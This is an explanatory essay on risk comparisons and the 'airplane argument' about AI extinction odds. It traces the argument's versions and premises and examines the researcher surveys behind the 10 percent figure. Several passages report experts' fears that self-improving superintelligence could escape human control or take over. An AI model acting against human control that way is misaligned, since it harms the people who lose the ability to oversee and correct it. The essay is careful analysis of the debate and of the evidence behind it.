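# The airplane argument and other risk comparisons for AI extinction odds

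## What a risk comparison is and what it can be used to claim

A risk comparison is a statement that explains one risk by comparing it with another risk, a standard or an alternative. Doctors, regulators, companies and campaigners use risk comparisons when a danger is unfamiliar or its probability is hard for most people to grasp. For example, a plant manager might tell neighbours that an emission is a tenth of the legal limit, or a doctor might compare the danger of an operation with the danger of leaving the disease untreated.

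Public warnings about AI use two sorts of comparison. Some speakers ask whether you would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and a 2023 statement lists the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The target risk is the one the speaker wants to explain, in this case human extinction caused by AI. The reference risk is the familiar danger used for comparison, such as a plane crash or a nuclear war.

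The US National Research Council distinguishes a hazard, the harm something could do, from a risk, which also includes how likely that harm is. A coast that gets a severe hurricane every 200 years faces the same hazard as one that gets an equally severe hurricane every 20 years, but only a tenth of the risk. Two dangers can also be equally likely but differ enormously in the harm they would do.

### Why a bare probability is hard to judge

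Hardly anyone knows how dangerous a lifetime risk of 0.047 is, though most people know how long 3 feet is. The example comes from *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers by Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic. Rewriting the number as 47 in 1,000, or about 1 in 21, makes it easier to read, but a homeowner still cannot tell from it whether to ignore the risk or move out.

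Small probabilities are the hardest to understand. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021), which covers chances of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, starts from the premise that a number alone gives people no sense of quantity. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the likelihood of a serious accident, together with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. People needed fairly rich context to do so, including comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale.

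The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a risk comparison to explain the danger of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. According to its public guide *Health Risk of Radon*, about 7 in 1,000 people who have never smoked could get lung cancer if they lived their whole lives with radon at 4 picocuries per litre of air. Few readers have a feel for picocuries or for a risk of 7 in 1,000, so the agency adds a reference risk, saying that this is about the risk of dying in a car crash.

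The car crash comparison is one line of a longer table. At five times that radon level, a never-smoker's risk is 35 times the risk of drowning, and at half that level, it matches the risk of dying from poison. This kind of chart or table, called a risk ladder, ranks several risks by size so that readers can see where one of them falls. The National Research Council's *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication* (1989) explains that using several reference risks helps because people may badly misjudge any single risk, even a familiar one, and experts may dispute its size.

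Risk ladders also have faults. The same chapter reprints one that runs from smoking a pack a day, through driving and diet soda, down to lightning and tornadoes. Its scale is logarithmic, so equal distances on the page represent very different steps in risk, and some readers will miss that. It omits uncertainties and periods of exposure, and it does not make clear whether the deaths are per million people exposed or per million people in the country. IMI PROTECT's *Introduction to risk ladders and risk scales*, from a European project on the safety of medicines, adds that designers often give no reason for the reference risks they choose. A list that names several dangers without giving their sizes, like the 2023 statement about AI, is not a risk ladder.

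### Size, acceptability and priority

Suppose someone tells a family of never-smokers, with radon at 4 picocuries per litre in the house, that their risk is about the same as the risk of dying in a car crash. The speaker could be making any of three claims:

- **Size:** the radon risk is as large as the car risk.
- **Acceptability:** you accept the car risk, so you should accept the radon. (Or, for a reference risk that people turn down: you refuse that one, so refuse this one.)
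- **Priority:** radon deserves as much attention as road safety.

The size claim is factual, so it can be wrong. To check it, a reader needs to know whether both numbers cover the same outcome, length of time and sort of people. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) criticizes an earlier comparison of radon with car accidents for not giving the respective levels of exposure, leaving out harms short of death, and using a unit that most people do not know.

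Even estimates of the car risk vary. The council's chapter on misconceptions puts driving deaths at about 240 a year per million people, or about 1.8 percent over a 75-year life. EPA's line for never-smokers implies 0.7 percent. Its line for smokers at the same radon level gives a risk of 62 in 1,000, which EPA describes as five times the car risk, implying a car risk of about 1.2 percent. Some of the difference comes from rounding and some from the age of the data, since EPA used figures from 1999 to 2001. Any of the three estimates is accurate enough for a homeowner who only wants to know whether the risk from radon is closer to the risk from cars or from meteorites.

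The acceptability of a risk, meaning whether someone should take it, depends on benefits, consent and alternatives as well as probability. A family benefits from driving to work but not from having radon in the basement. For most adults, driving is also a voluntary risk, meaning one they chose and could have declined, while a family may have lived with radon for years without knowing it was there.

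Whether a risk is acceptable does not follow from its size, because the same comparison can support opposite advice. Suppose the radon in a house is about as dangerous as driving. One person could argue "you drive anyway, so live with the radon," and another could argue "you wear a seat belt, so fix the house." Choosing between them requires a reason other than the size of the risk.

The National Research Council calls the reasoning faulty in its usual form, which is that a person who accepts 240 deaths per million from driving ought to accept 10 per million from some other hazard. Fischhoff points out in *Risk*, a guide to controversies that he wrote for the council's committee, that people do not necessarily find the risks they have tolerated acceptable, so their behaviour may not show what they find acceptable. Polls showed them unhappy with how the authorities had managed risks in the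 past. For example, a commuter with no bus may drive to work and still think the danger on the road is unacceptable.

EPA's advice does not follow the size of the risk either. It tells never-smokers at 4 picocuries of radon per litre, who face a risk of 7 in 1,000, to fix their homes. Smokers at 2 picocuries face a risk more than four times as large, about 32 in 1,000, but the agency tells them to stop smoking and to *consider* fixing their homes. The difference is reasonable because levels below 2 picocuries are hard to reach, according to the same table, and smokers can also reduce their risk by quitting.

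Setting priorities requires facts that neither the family nor the speaker has mentioned. The risk of 7 in 1,000 applies to a house with three times the average indoor level of radon, so it does not give the national death toll. EPA estimates that radon causes about 21,000 deaths a year in the United States, with a range from 8,000 to 45,000, and that only about 2,900 of these are among people who never smoked. To set a budget, a health department would also want to know how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent and how much others are already spending. A small risk with a cheap remedy can deserve attention before a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

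By the National Research Council's figures, the yearly risk of dying in a fire is about a tenth of the risk from driving, but that is no reason for a homeowner to neglect a faulty stove. People can take reasonable precautions against both risks, and they need to prioritize only when the two compete for the same money or time.

For decades, researchers have complained about people using comparisons of the size of risks to support other claims. Radiation scientists were recommending comparisons between unrelated risks in the 1960s. When Lord Rothschild, a British scientist and government adviser, promoted them in a BBC lecture in 1978, an editorial in *Nature* responded by calling them "the kindergarten of risk." Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) took a milder view in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They thought that comparing unrelated risks might give useful perspective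 on size, if the comparison was framed carefully and used to claim no more than that. But they objected to using comparisons to decide which risks to ignore, which to worry about and how much reduction to seek.

Speakers rarely say which of the three claims they mean, and the words can be identical for all three. In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993), Sandman, who co-wrote the 1988 manual, gives a checklist for people about to use a comparison. His questions include whether the speaker really wants to make the size of the risk clear or wants to "show up" opponents, and whether the comparison seems to pre-empt the decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

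### Credence and frequency

A size claim compares two probabilities, but one may be a frequency and the other a credence. A frequency is how often something has happened, measured per flight, per year or per person exposed. A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, expressed as a probability.

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before he flips a coin. They answer 50–50. He flips, looks, covers the coin and asks again. Most people hesitate, then repeat 50–50. This second answer can only be a credence, because the coin has landed and the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance of the result. Spiegelhalter argues that the first answer also involved judgment. He sometimes demonstrates this by using a two-headed coin, which shows that the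 audience's 50–50 depended on trusting him.

Weather forecasts combine the two ideas. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that when the US National Weather Service gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it means a 30 percent chance of at least a hundredth of an inch at a particular point over a stated period. Nobody can measure whether 30 percent was right for a particular Tuesday, because that day happens only once. But forecasters issue such numbers every day, so someone can collect all the days on which they gave 30 percent and count how many were wet. If about 30 in 100 were, the forecasters' credences have a good record.

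If an event has never happened, there are no past occurrences to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains the problem this creates for the view that probability is frequency. On that view, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed only once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Many events, such as a particular presidential election, cannot be repeated, yet it still seems natural to give them probabilities between 0 and 1. Those probabilities have to come from something other than counting past occurrences.

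Human extinction is an event of this kind, so extinction odds are credences. Extinction odds here means a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or an equally bad outcome, with or without a stated period. The airline accident record is a frequency. The radon estimate is in between, because researchers counted lung cancers among miners and in homes, then needed a model to estimate the risk for a given house from those counts.

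None of this rules out the comparison. By a principle the encyclopedia also discusses, someone who knows only that a thing happens in 10 percent of cases should have a credence of 10 percent that it will happen in the next case. In a bet, that credence works like any other 10 percent. A frequency and a credence differ in how a doubter can check them. A passenger who doubts an airline's crash rate can look up the flights and crashes, but a person who doubts a credence has to examine the reasons of whoever holds it.

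### Comparisons that reassure and comparisons that alarm

According to the 1988 manual, most comparisons from company spokespeople are meant to reassure. The speaker believes the target risk is small and compares it to a larger one that people already live with. The manual's classic bad example is telling a public meeting that a factory's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The audience hears that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving, and that people who drive have lost their right to object. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* calls this a false argument from a flawed premise.

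The manual treats alarming comparisons as equally important but gives them much less space. In an alarming comparison, the speaker believes that the risk is large and compares it to something people already fear or refuse. EPA's radon table is an example, since its purpose is to get people to fix their houses, and so are both of the AI comparisons.

Laid out as arguments, the two are mirror images:

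- **Reassuring:** you accept the reference risk; the target risk is no larger; so accept the target risk.
- **Alarming:** you refuse the reference risk; the target risk is at least as large; so refuse the target risk.

Both comparisons rely on the same unstated premise, that only the size of the risk matters to the decision. An objection to the reassuring comparison with driving to a meeting therefore also applies to the alarming one, unless the speaker can show that benefits, consent and alternatives are similar for the two risks being compared.

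People may react differently to a comparison that warns them than to one that reassures them. According to the manual, people at a public meeting resent the company's comparison because they know the company gains if they calm down. Someone who warns of a danger may also have interests, but different ones. The consequences for the listener differ too, since a false reassurance leaves people exposed to the danger, while a false alarm leads them to spend money or effort or to give up a benefit. Most of the experiments on risk comparisons grew out of disputes over chemicals, asbestos and radiation, in which somebody wanted the public to worry less.

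## The airplane argument: its origin, versions and premises

The airplane argument is a warning that compares the risk of human extinction from AI to the risk of a plane crash. Its proponents reason that people would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, so companies should not keep building AI the way they do now if the odds of extinction are similar. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, brought the comparison to a wide audience in March 2023 with a talk and a newspaper essay. Other people have since changed who gives the warning, how high the odds are and who is to blame. Each change alters what has to be true for the argument to work.

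### The talk and the essay

In an interview about the documentary *The AI Doc*, Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the work began in January 2023 with calls from people inside AI labs. He and Raskin then interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, and took the resulting presentation to New York, Washington and San Francisco. They showed it to heads of institutions and major media organizations, according to *The AI Dilemma* (2023), Center for Humane Technology's podcast release of the talk.

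Harris and Raskin introduce the plane early in the talk, which they gave shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. They cite a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI at 10 percent or more. They compare this to half of a plane's engineers telling you "there's a 10% chance that everybody goes down." They ask, "Would you get on that plane?" and add that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane."

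A few minutes later, Raskin describes the fear that AI becomes smarter than humans, improves itself and carries out a careless wish in a lethal way. He calls this a real concern but says it is not what they have come to talk about. Most of what follows is about nearer dangers, such as surveillance through walls and software that finds security holes. The 10 percent in the plane question does not measure how likely those dangers are.

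The historian Yuval Noah Harari joined Harris and Raskin in writing *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), which appeared in the New York Times on 24 March 2023. They open by imagining that, as you board a plane, "half the engineers who built it" tell you there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone, and they ask, "Would you still board?" They widen the outcome from extinction to include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." They also say that technology companies are racing "to put all of humanity on that plane," which leaves humanity without the choice that the passenger has in the opening question.

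The essay also answers two objections. The first is that AI will bring cures and clean energy, and the three reply that the height of a skyscraper does not matter if its foundation collapses. The second is that China will win if the West slows down, and they reply that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could be the reason the West loses. They want companies to deploy AI no faster than societies can safely absorb it, and governments to buy time to modernize their institutions, but they do not ask anyone to stop building AI.

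Raskin used the comparison again that spring in a television interview with news anchor Lester Holt. Holt answered, "Leave me at the gate!", according to a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Video Link*. Holt had just asked Raskin for his own view of the odds, and Raskin had said, "I don't know!" One forum reader found the analogy helpful and expected to use it in future.

Retellings soon began to change the details. By May 2023, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) was attributing the 10 percent to researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to," as if the two had collected the odds in their own interviews.

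### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and explained why in a public post. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds.

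Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed him. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and said of the probability, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views.

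Axios explained the uproar with an airplane analogy. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. In this version, the danger is in the future aircraft rather than the one at the gate, so a passenger could fly today and still object to what Boeing is building.

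That fits Hubinger's warning better than the 2023 question does, because he fears future systems more than the chatbots people already use. But it also removes the easy answer of declining to board, since the aircraft does not exist yet, so the refusal has to come from Boeing or whoever regulates it.

Axios used the scene to describe how people outside the labs heard the warnings, and noted that inside a lab "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Others rejected the warning itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Her article also gave the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said within a decade. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

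### Three versions of the argument

In the engineers' version, from 2023, the reason to refuse to board is that the plane's builders are worried. A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft, so she has to rely on people who can. If half of them are afraid of it, she has no better authority for believing it is safe. Raskin could therefore ask Holt the question without an estimate of his own.

The exact figure matters less than it seems to. If the other half of the engineers are certain that the plane will not crash, and the passenger trusts both halves equally, her estimate of the chance of a crash is 5 percent, the average of 10 percent and zero. She would still refuse to board. Doubts about the engineers' motives weaken the argument more. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the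 public.

The odds version relies only on the probability of disaster. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) starts from an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction over the coming decades. In the essay's version of the scene, a flight attendant gives the warning, and the author gets off even though flight attendants do not design aircraft. The author then replaces the plane with a bottle of water that has a 10 percent chance of containing poison. The argument is just as strong with the bottle, because the plane was only an example of odds that people refuse.

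Politicians have used the odds version too. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt opened the debate and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. According to the official record (Hansard, 2026), Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited expert estimates of 5 to 20 percent and then said, "Even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry." The lower threshold makes the argument harder to reject, because even a tenth of the experts' estimates would be a risk that aviation would not take. It does not answer people like Shendruk, who doubts that the estimates measure anything.

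In the airline-chief version, an airline's chief executive tells passengers that their plane may well kill them and then wishes them a pleasant flight. The complaint is that the company is wrong to sell tickets while giving such a warning. Coxon made a similar charge against the two labs and acted on it by leaving.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, makes the same complaint without the airplane comparison. He criticizes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In November, Christiano told an audience there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would stop them living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins asks why people who believe such things do not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls.

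This version can persuade even someone who thinks the odds are nonsense. If executives believe their own numbers, they are putting everyone in terrible danger, and if they don't, they are frightening the public for no good reason. But an executive who believes the odds may also think that rivals would build more dangerous AI if he quit. Christiano, for example, joined the board's safety committee, where he may be able to do more about the danger than he could from outside. Whether that is a good excuse for taking part depends on how labs compete, which the airline story leaves out.

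### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. You would refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it.
2. The people who know AI best give comparable odds that AI will cause human extinction.
3. Developing AI is like boarding that plane in every respect that matters to the refusal.
4. So the development of AI should not go ahead as it is.

The three versions lean on these premises differently:

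| Version | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' | Needs it: you refuse because the builders are worried | The experts must deserve trust, but their figure can be rough | Benefits, consent and alternatives must be similar, and researchers must know AI roughly as engineers know a plane |
| Odds | Needs it: you refuse at that number, whoever gives it | The figure must be about right | Benefits, consent and alternatives must be similar |
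| Airline-chief | Does not need it | The company must give such odds, but they can be wrong | The company must be able to prevent the danger by stopping, as an airline can |

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Holt did not need to think about his answer, and a passenger who stays behind usually loses only a trip.

Premise 2 is less clear than it looks because the odds people quote together are often for different outcomes or periods. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Hinton's is for extinction over an unspecified number of decades. Axios lists both beside a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but his figure is for things going "really, really badly." Christiano's 20 percent includes collateral damage, so it is not a figure for extinction. The odds of a plane crash are clearer because everyone knows what a crash is and the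 flight is over within a day.

Some of the odds also depend on what people decide to do. Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. An engineer might similarly say that a plane has even odds of crashing if the airline skips the inspection. Such odds suit the argument well, because its conclusion is only that AI should not go ahead *as it is*. The danger they describe comes from how companies are building AI, which the companies could change.

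Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, partly because it is unclear what counts as boarding. In the 2023 talk, it means releasing AI models to the public. Coxon instead sees the danger in the race inside the labs towards systems that improve themselves. If he is right, boarding would happen when a lab trained or ran such a system internally, so slowing the release of products would not prevent it.

Another difficulty is that refusing to build superintelligence may not make anyone safe, whereas a passenger who stays at the gate cannot die in the crash. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that risks of "10% or so" were "pretty significant," but he opposed a one-sided moratorium because he worried even more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. He took the odds in premise 2 seriously but rejected premise 3, since people in a country that stops could still be killed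 by a superintelligence built elsewhere. Harris had already conceded part of this to Holt in 2023, when he agreed that asking one company to pause was unrealistic and proposed bringing the companies together, on the model of the nuclear test ban treaty.

### What the argument could justify

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to decide what should happen instead. A passenger who refuses to board can take another flight or go home, but neither option has an obvious equivalent for AI.

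The odds version gives the most direct support for stopping. If a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, so is any plan that leaves the chance at 10 percent. Strasburger concluded that a moratorium and binding international regulation were "our only hope." But the passenger would board once mechanics had fixed the plane, so her refusal justifies a halt only while the odds stay high, and a permanent ban only if nobody will ever be able to lower them.

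Harari and colleagues drew the milder conclusion that we should delay. The engineers' version supports this well, since a passenger who hears the builders disagree has good reason to wait while they look into the problem. Amodei made a similar proposal in September 2026, when, according to Franzen, he called for labs and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, with more outside observers. A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

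People are willing to fly because somebody other than the airline checks the aircraft, and the case for regulation draws on this. Harari and colleagues make the same point with medicines, which drug companies cannot sell without safety checks. The airline-chief version supports narrower rules, aimed at the company. A regulator could require a lab that publishes alarming odds to explain why it is continuing, or make it liable for the harm it predicts. Such rules might change how one lab behaves without making anybody else's AI safer.

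Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses a plane to demand proof of safety. In an interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he compares living with AI more powerful than ourselves to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands. It would have to work perfectly forever without ever having had a test flight, and he thinks we cannot board unless we are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job." (Two months later he compared the AI race to Russian roulette, as reported by Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.)

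Russell's version of the argument doesn't depend on a probability, so it avoids the dispute over the 10 percent figure. It replaces premise 2 with just the claim that nobody has shown AI to be safe, and it puts the burden of proof on the companies. The Center for Humane Technology also wanted AI's makers, not citizens, to bear that burden. The drawback of Russell's version is that no real aircraft meets its "absolutely sure" standard.

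Russell told Handelsblatt (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026) that companies should have to prove their AI is safe and benefits people, but that "safe" is hard to define for AI and fairly easy to define for a plane. A regulator who demanded this proof would first have to specify what AI must not do and how often it may fail.

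## What stands behind the ten percent

Premise 2 of the airplane argument is that the people who know AI best give comparable odds of extinction. In 2023, Harris, Raskin and Harari relied on a survey of researchers who publish on machine learning. The warnings of 2026 came from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. A person could trust one group and not the other, so it matters which group the 10 percent comes from.

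### How 162 answers became half of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in the summer of 2022. It emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of them replied, or 17 percent. AI Impacts lists the New York Times essay by Harari and colleagues among the publications that cited the survey's results.

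To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. The 10 percent comes from a question that only 162 people answered. They estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them, or about 81 people, gave 10 percent or more.

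In their talk, Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction. They left out disempowerment, in which people might survive but permanently lose control of their future, an outcome with no equivalent in a plane crash.

Other respondents got a broader question, about the same outcome from "future AI advances" of any kind, and their median was 5 percent. That is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggests that this might just be because different people got the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. People tend to write round numbers. If 49 people in 100 write 10 percent or more and the rest write 5 percent or less, the median is 5 percent, and if two of the rest write 10 percent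 instead, the median doubles.

The survey also asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero.

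The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in a 2023 blog post subtitled *Fact-checking a widespread claim* and was "not convinced" by the survey. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin recommended Mitchell's post and said Harris and Harari's claim wasn't true.

Critics say that too few people answered the question and that too few answered the survey at all. The first problem is less serious. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and with 162 respondents, the margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points either way. The small number of answers also doesn't mean that people were avoiding the subject. Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that on average 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it.

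Random assignment doesn't correct for the 83 percent who never replied. If worried researchers were more likely to take the survey, the answers would be too high. To try to prevent this, AI Impacts left risk out of the invitation and, according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, usually offered to pay people for completing the survey. According to its FAQ, only about 10 percent of respondents in 2023 had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

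An audience that really did select itself gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked attendees at a Harvard event nearly the same question. Before the event started, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

AI Impacts therefore has a good case that its results did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it is defending a median of 5 percent, not the claim that half of AI researchers gave 10 percent or more. That claim was true of the people who answered one question in 2022 and nearly true of those who answered another.

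### The surveys since 2022

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale. It wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

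| What the question asked about | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | Median 5%; 48% gave at least 10% | Median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% | Median 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
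| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5% |

In 2023, only one of the four wordings drew answers of 10 percent or more from half the respondents. On the "extremely bad" question, which AI Impacts had used in both years, the share giving such answers fell by ten points. The wider pool of researchers does not obviously explain the fall, since Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues.

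People who cite the 2023 survey can avoid the problem Harris and Raskin had by giving the question's wording along with the number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build superintelligence, for example, cites the lowest figure, 38 percent, and says that the question assumed AI able to outperform humans at everything.

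The medians may also make the airplane argument look weaker than it is. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the plain extinction question, and their median answer was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent. A passenger who averaged estimates like these from the engineers would get well over 10 percent. But a few high answers can raise the mean, since one answer of 90 percent adds as much as nine answers of 10 percent.

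AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Researchers can also give alarming odds of extinction without it being their main concern. Karanam reports that in a University College London survey, only 3 percent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More named malicious use, misinformation or jobs. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can believe in a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that seem certain. But it suggests that many researchers don't treat their own odds the way a passenger would treat a warning about a plane.

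### Did these people build the plane?

An engineer who says a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing has presumably tested it or seen someone else's test results. She knows which part might fail and could tell the passengers.

In 2022, AI Impacts asked for something much looser, respondents' "current best guesses," in a survey it expected to take about 15 minutes. Respondents needed a recent paper at one of the chosen conferences, but the paper didn't have to be about the large models that people fear. Similarly, a survey of everyone who had recently published on aeronautics would include few of the engineers who built a particular plane.

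Researchers in the survey who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everybody else. This is the best evidence that worried people did not dominate the responses, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had given the question little thought. That further weakens the comparison with airplane engineers, because passengers would not defer to an engineer who had never considered whether the plane might crash.

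Several researchers who received the survey made related complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis." Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

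The answers may also not be what respondents really believe. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that machine learning researchers do not talk as if half of them thought their work had a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. One participant in the discussion of the post questioned whether respondents had taken everything into account when they answered. A researcher might write 10 percent after briefly following one line of argument, without being convinced by it.

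Employees of the leading companies resemble the engineers more closely. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's figure was similar. Coxon, who had trained such models, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear.

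Other insiders give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed in July, warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research.

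These people know the technology far better than a typical conference author, and some of their claims come from testing it. In a comment published with the statement, Dawn Song cites tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. But the AI that Hubinger fears hasn't been built yet, so nobody can test it.

The insiders' warnings also can't show what half the engineers think. People choose whether to resign, post or sign statements, and colleagues who are not worried have little reason to say anything, so the insiders who speak out are not a representative sample. Harris and Raskin's opening line about "half" of the plane's engineers takes its proportion from the survey, which has a reasonable sample of people who mostly did not build the plane, but its authority comes from the insiders who did.

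### A number that nobody can check

A deeper objection is that extinction odds are degrees of belief rather than observed frequencies, which would be true even with perfect access to the engineers. Shendruk calls p(doom), the industry's nickname for these odds, "a hunch with a percent sign." She contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of aviation records, and with weather forecasts, which rest on physics and long experience. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

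The numbers do vary as one would expect if people were guessing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that run from 99.9 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to under 0.01 percent, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. The higher figure is about 10,000 times the lower. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of doom, but aircraft engineers who disagreed even roughly that much would not have a usable estimate. Shendruk also cites a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 experts, in which estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 percent in nearly every group. She says the individual numbers are baseless, so their average is too.

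Waiting will not settle whose estimate was right. Suppose one researcher gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 1 percent. The first gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99 percent, so survival would barely favour one estimate over the other. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them.

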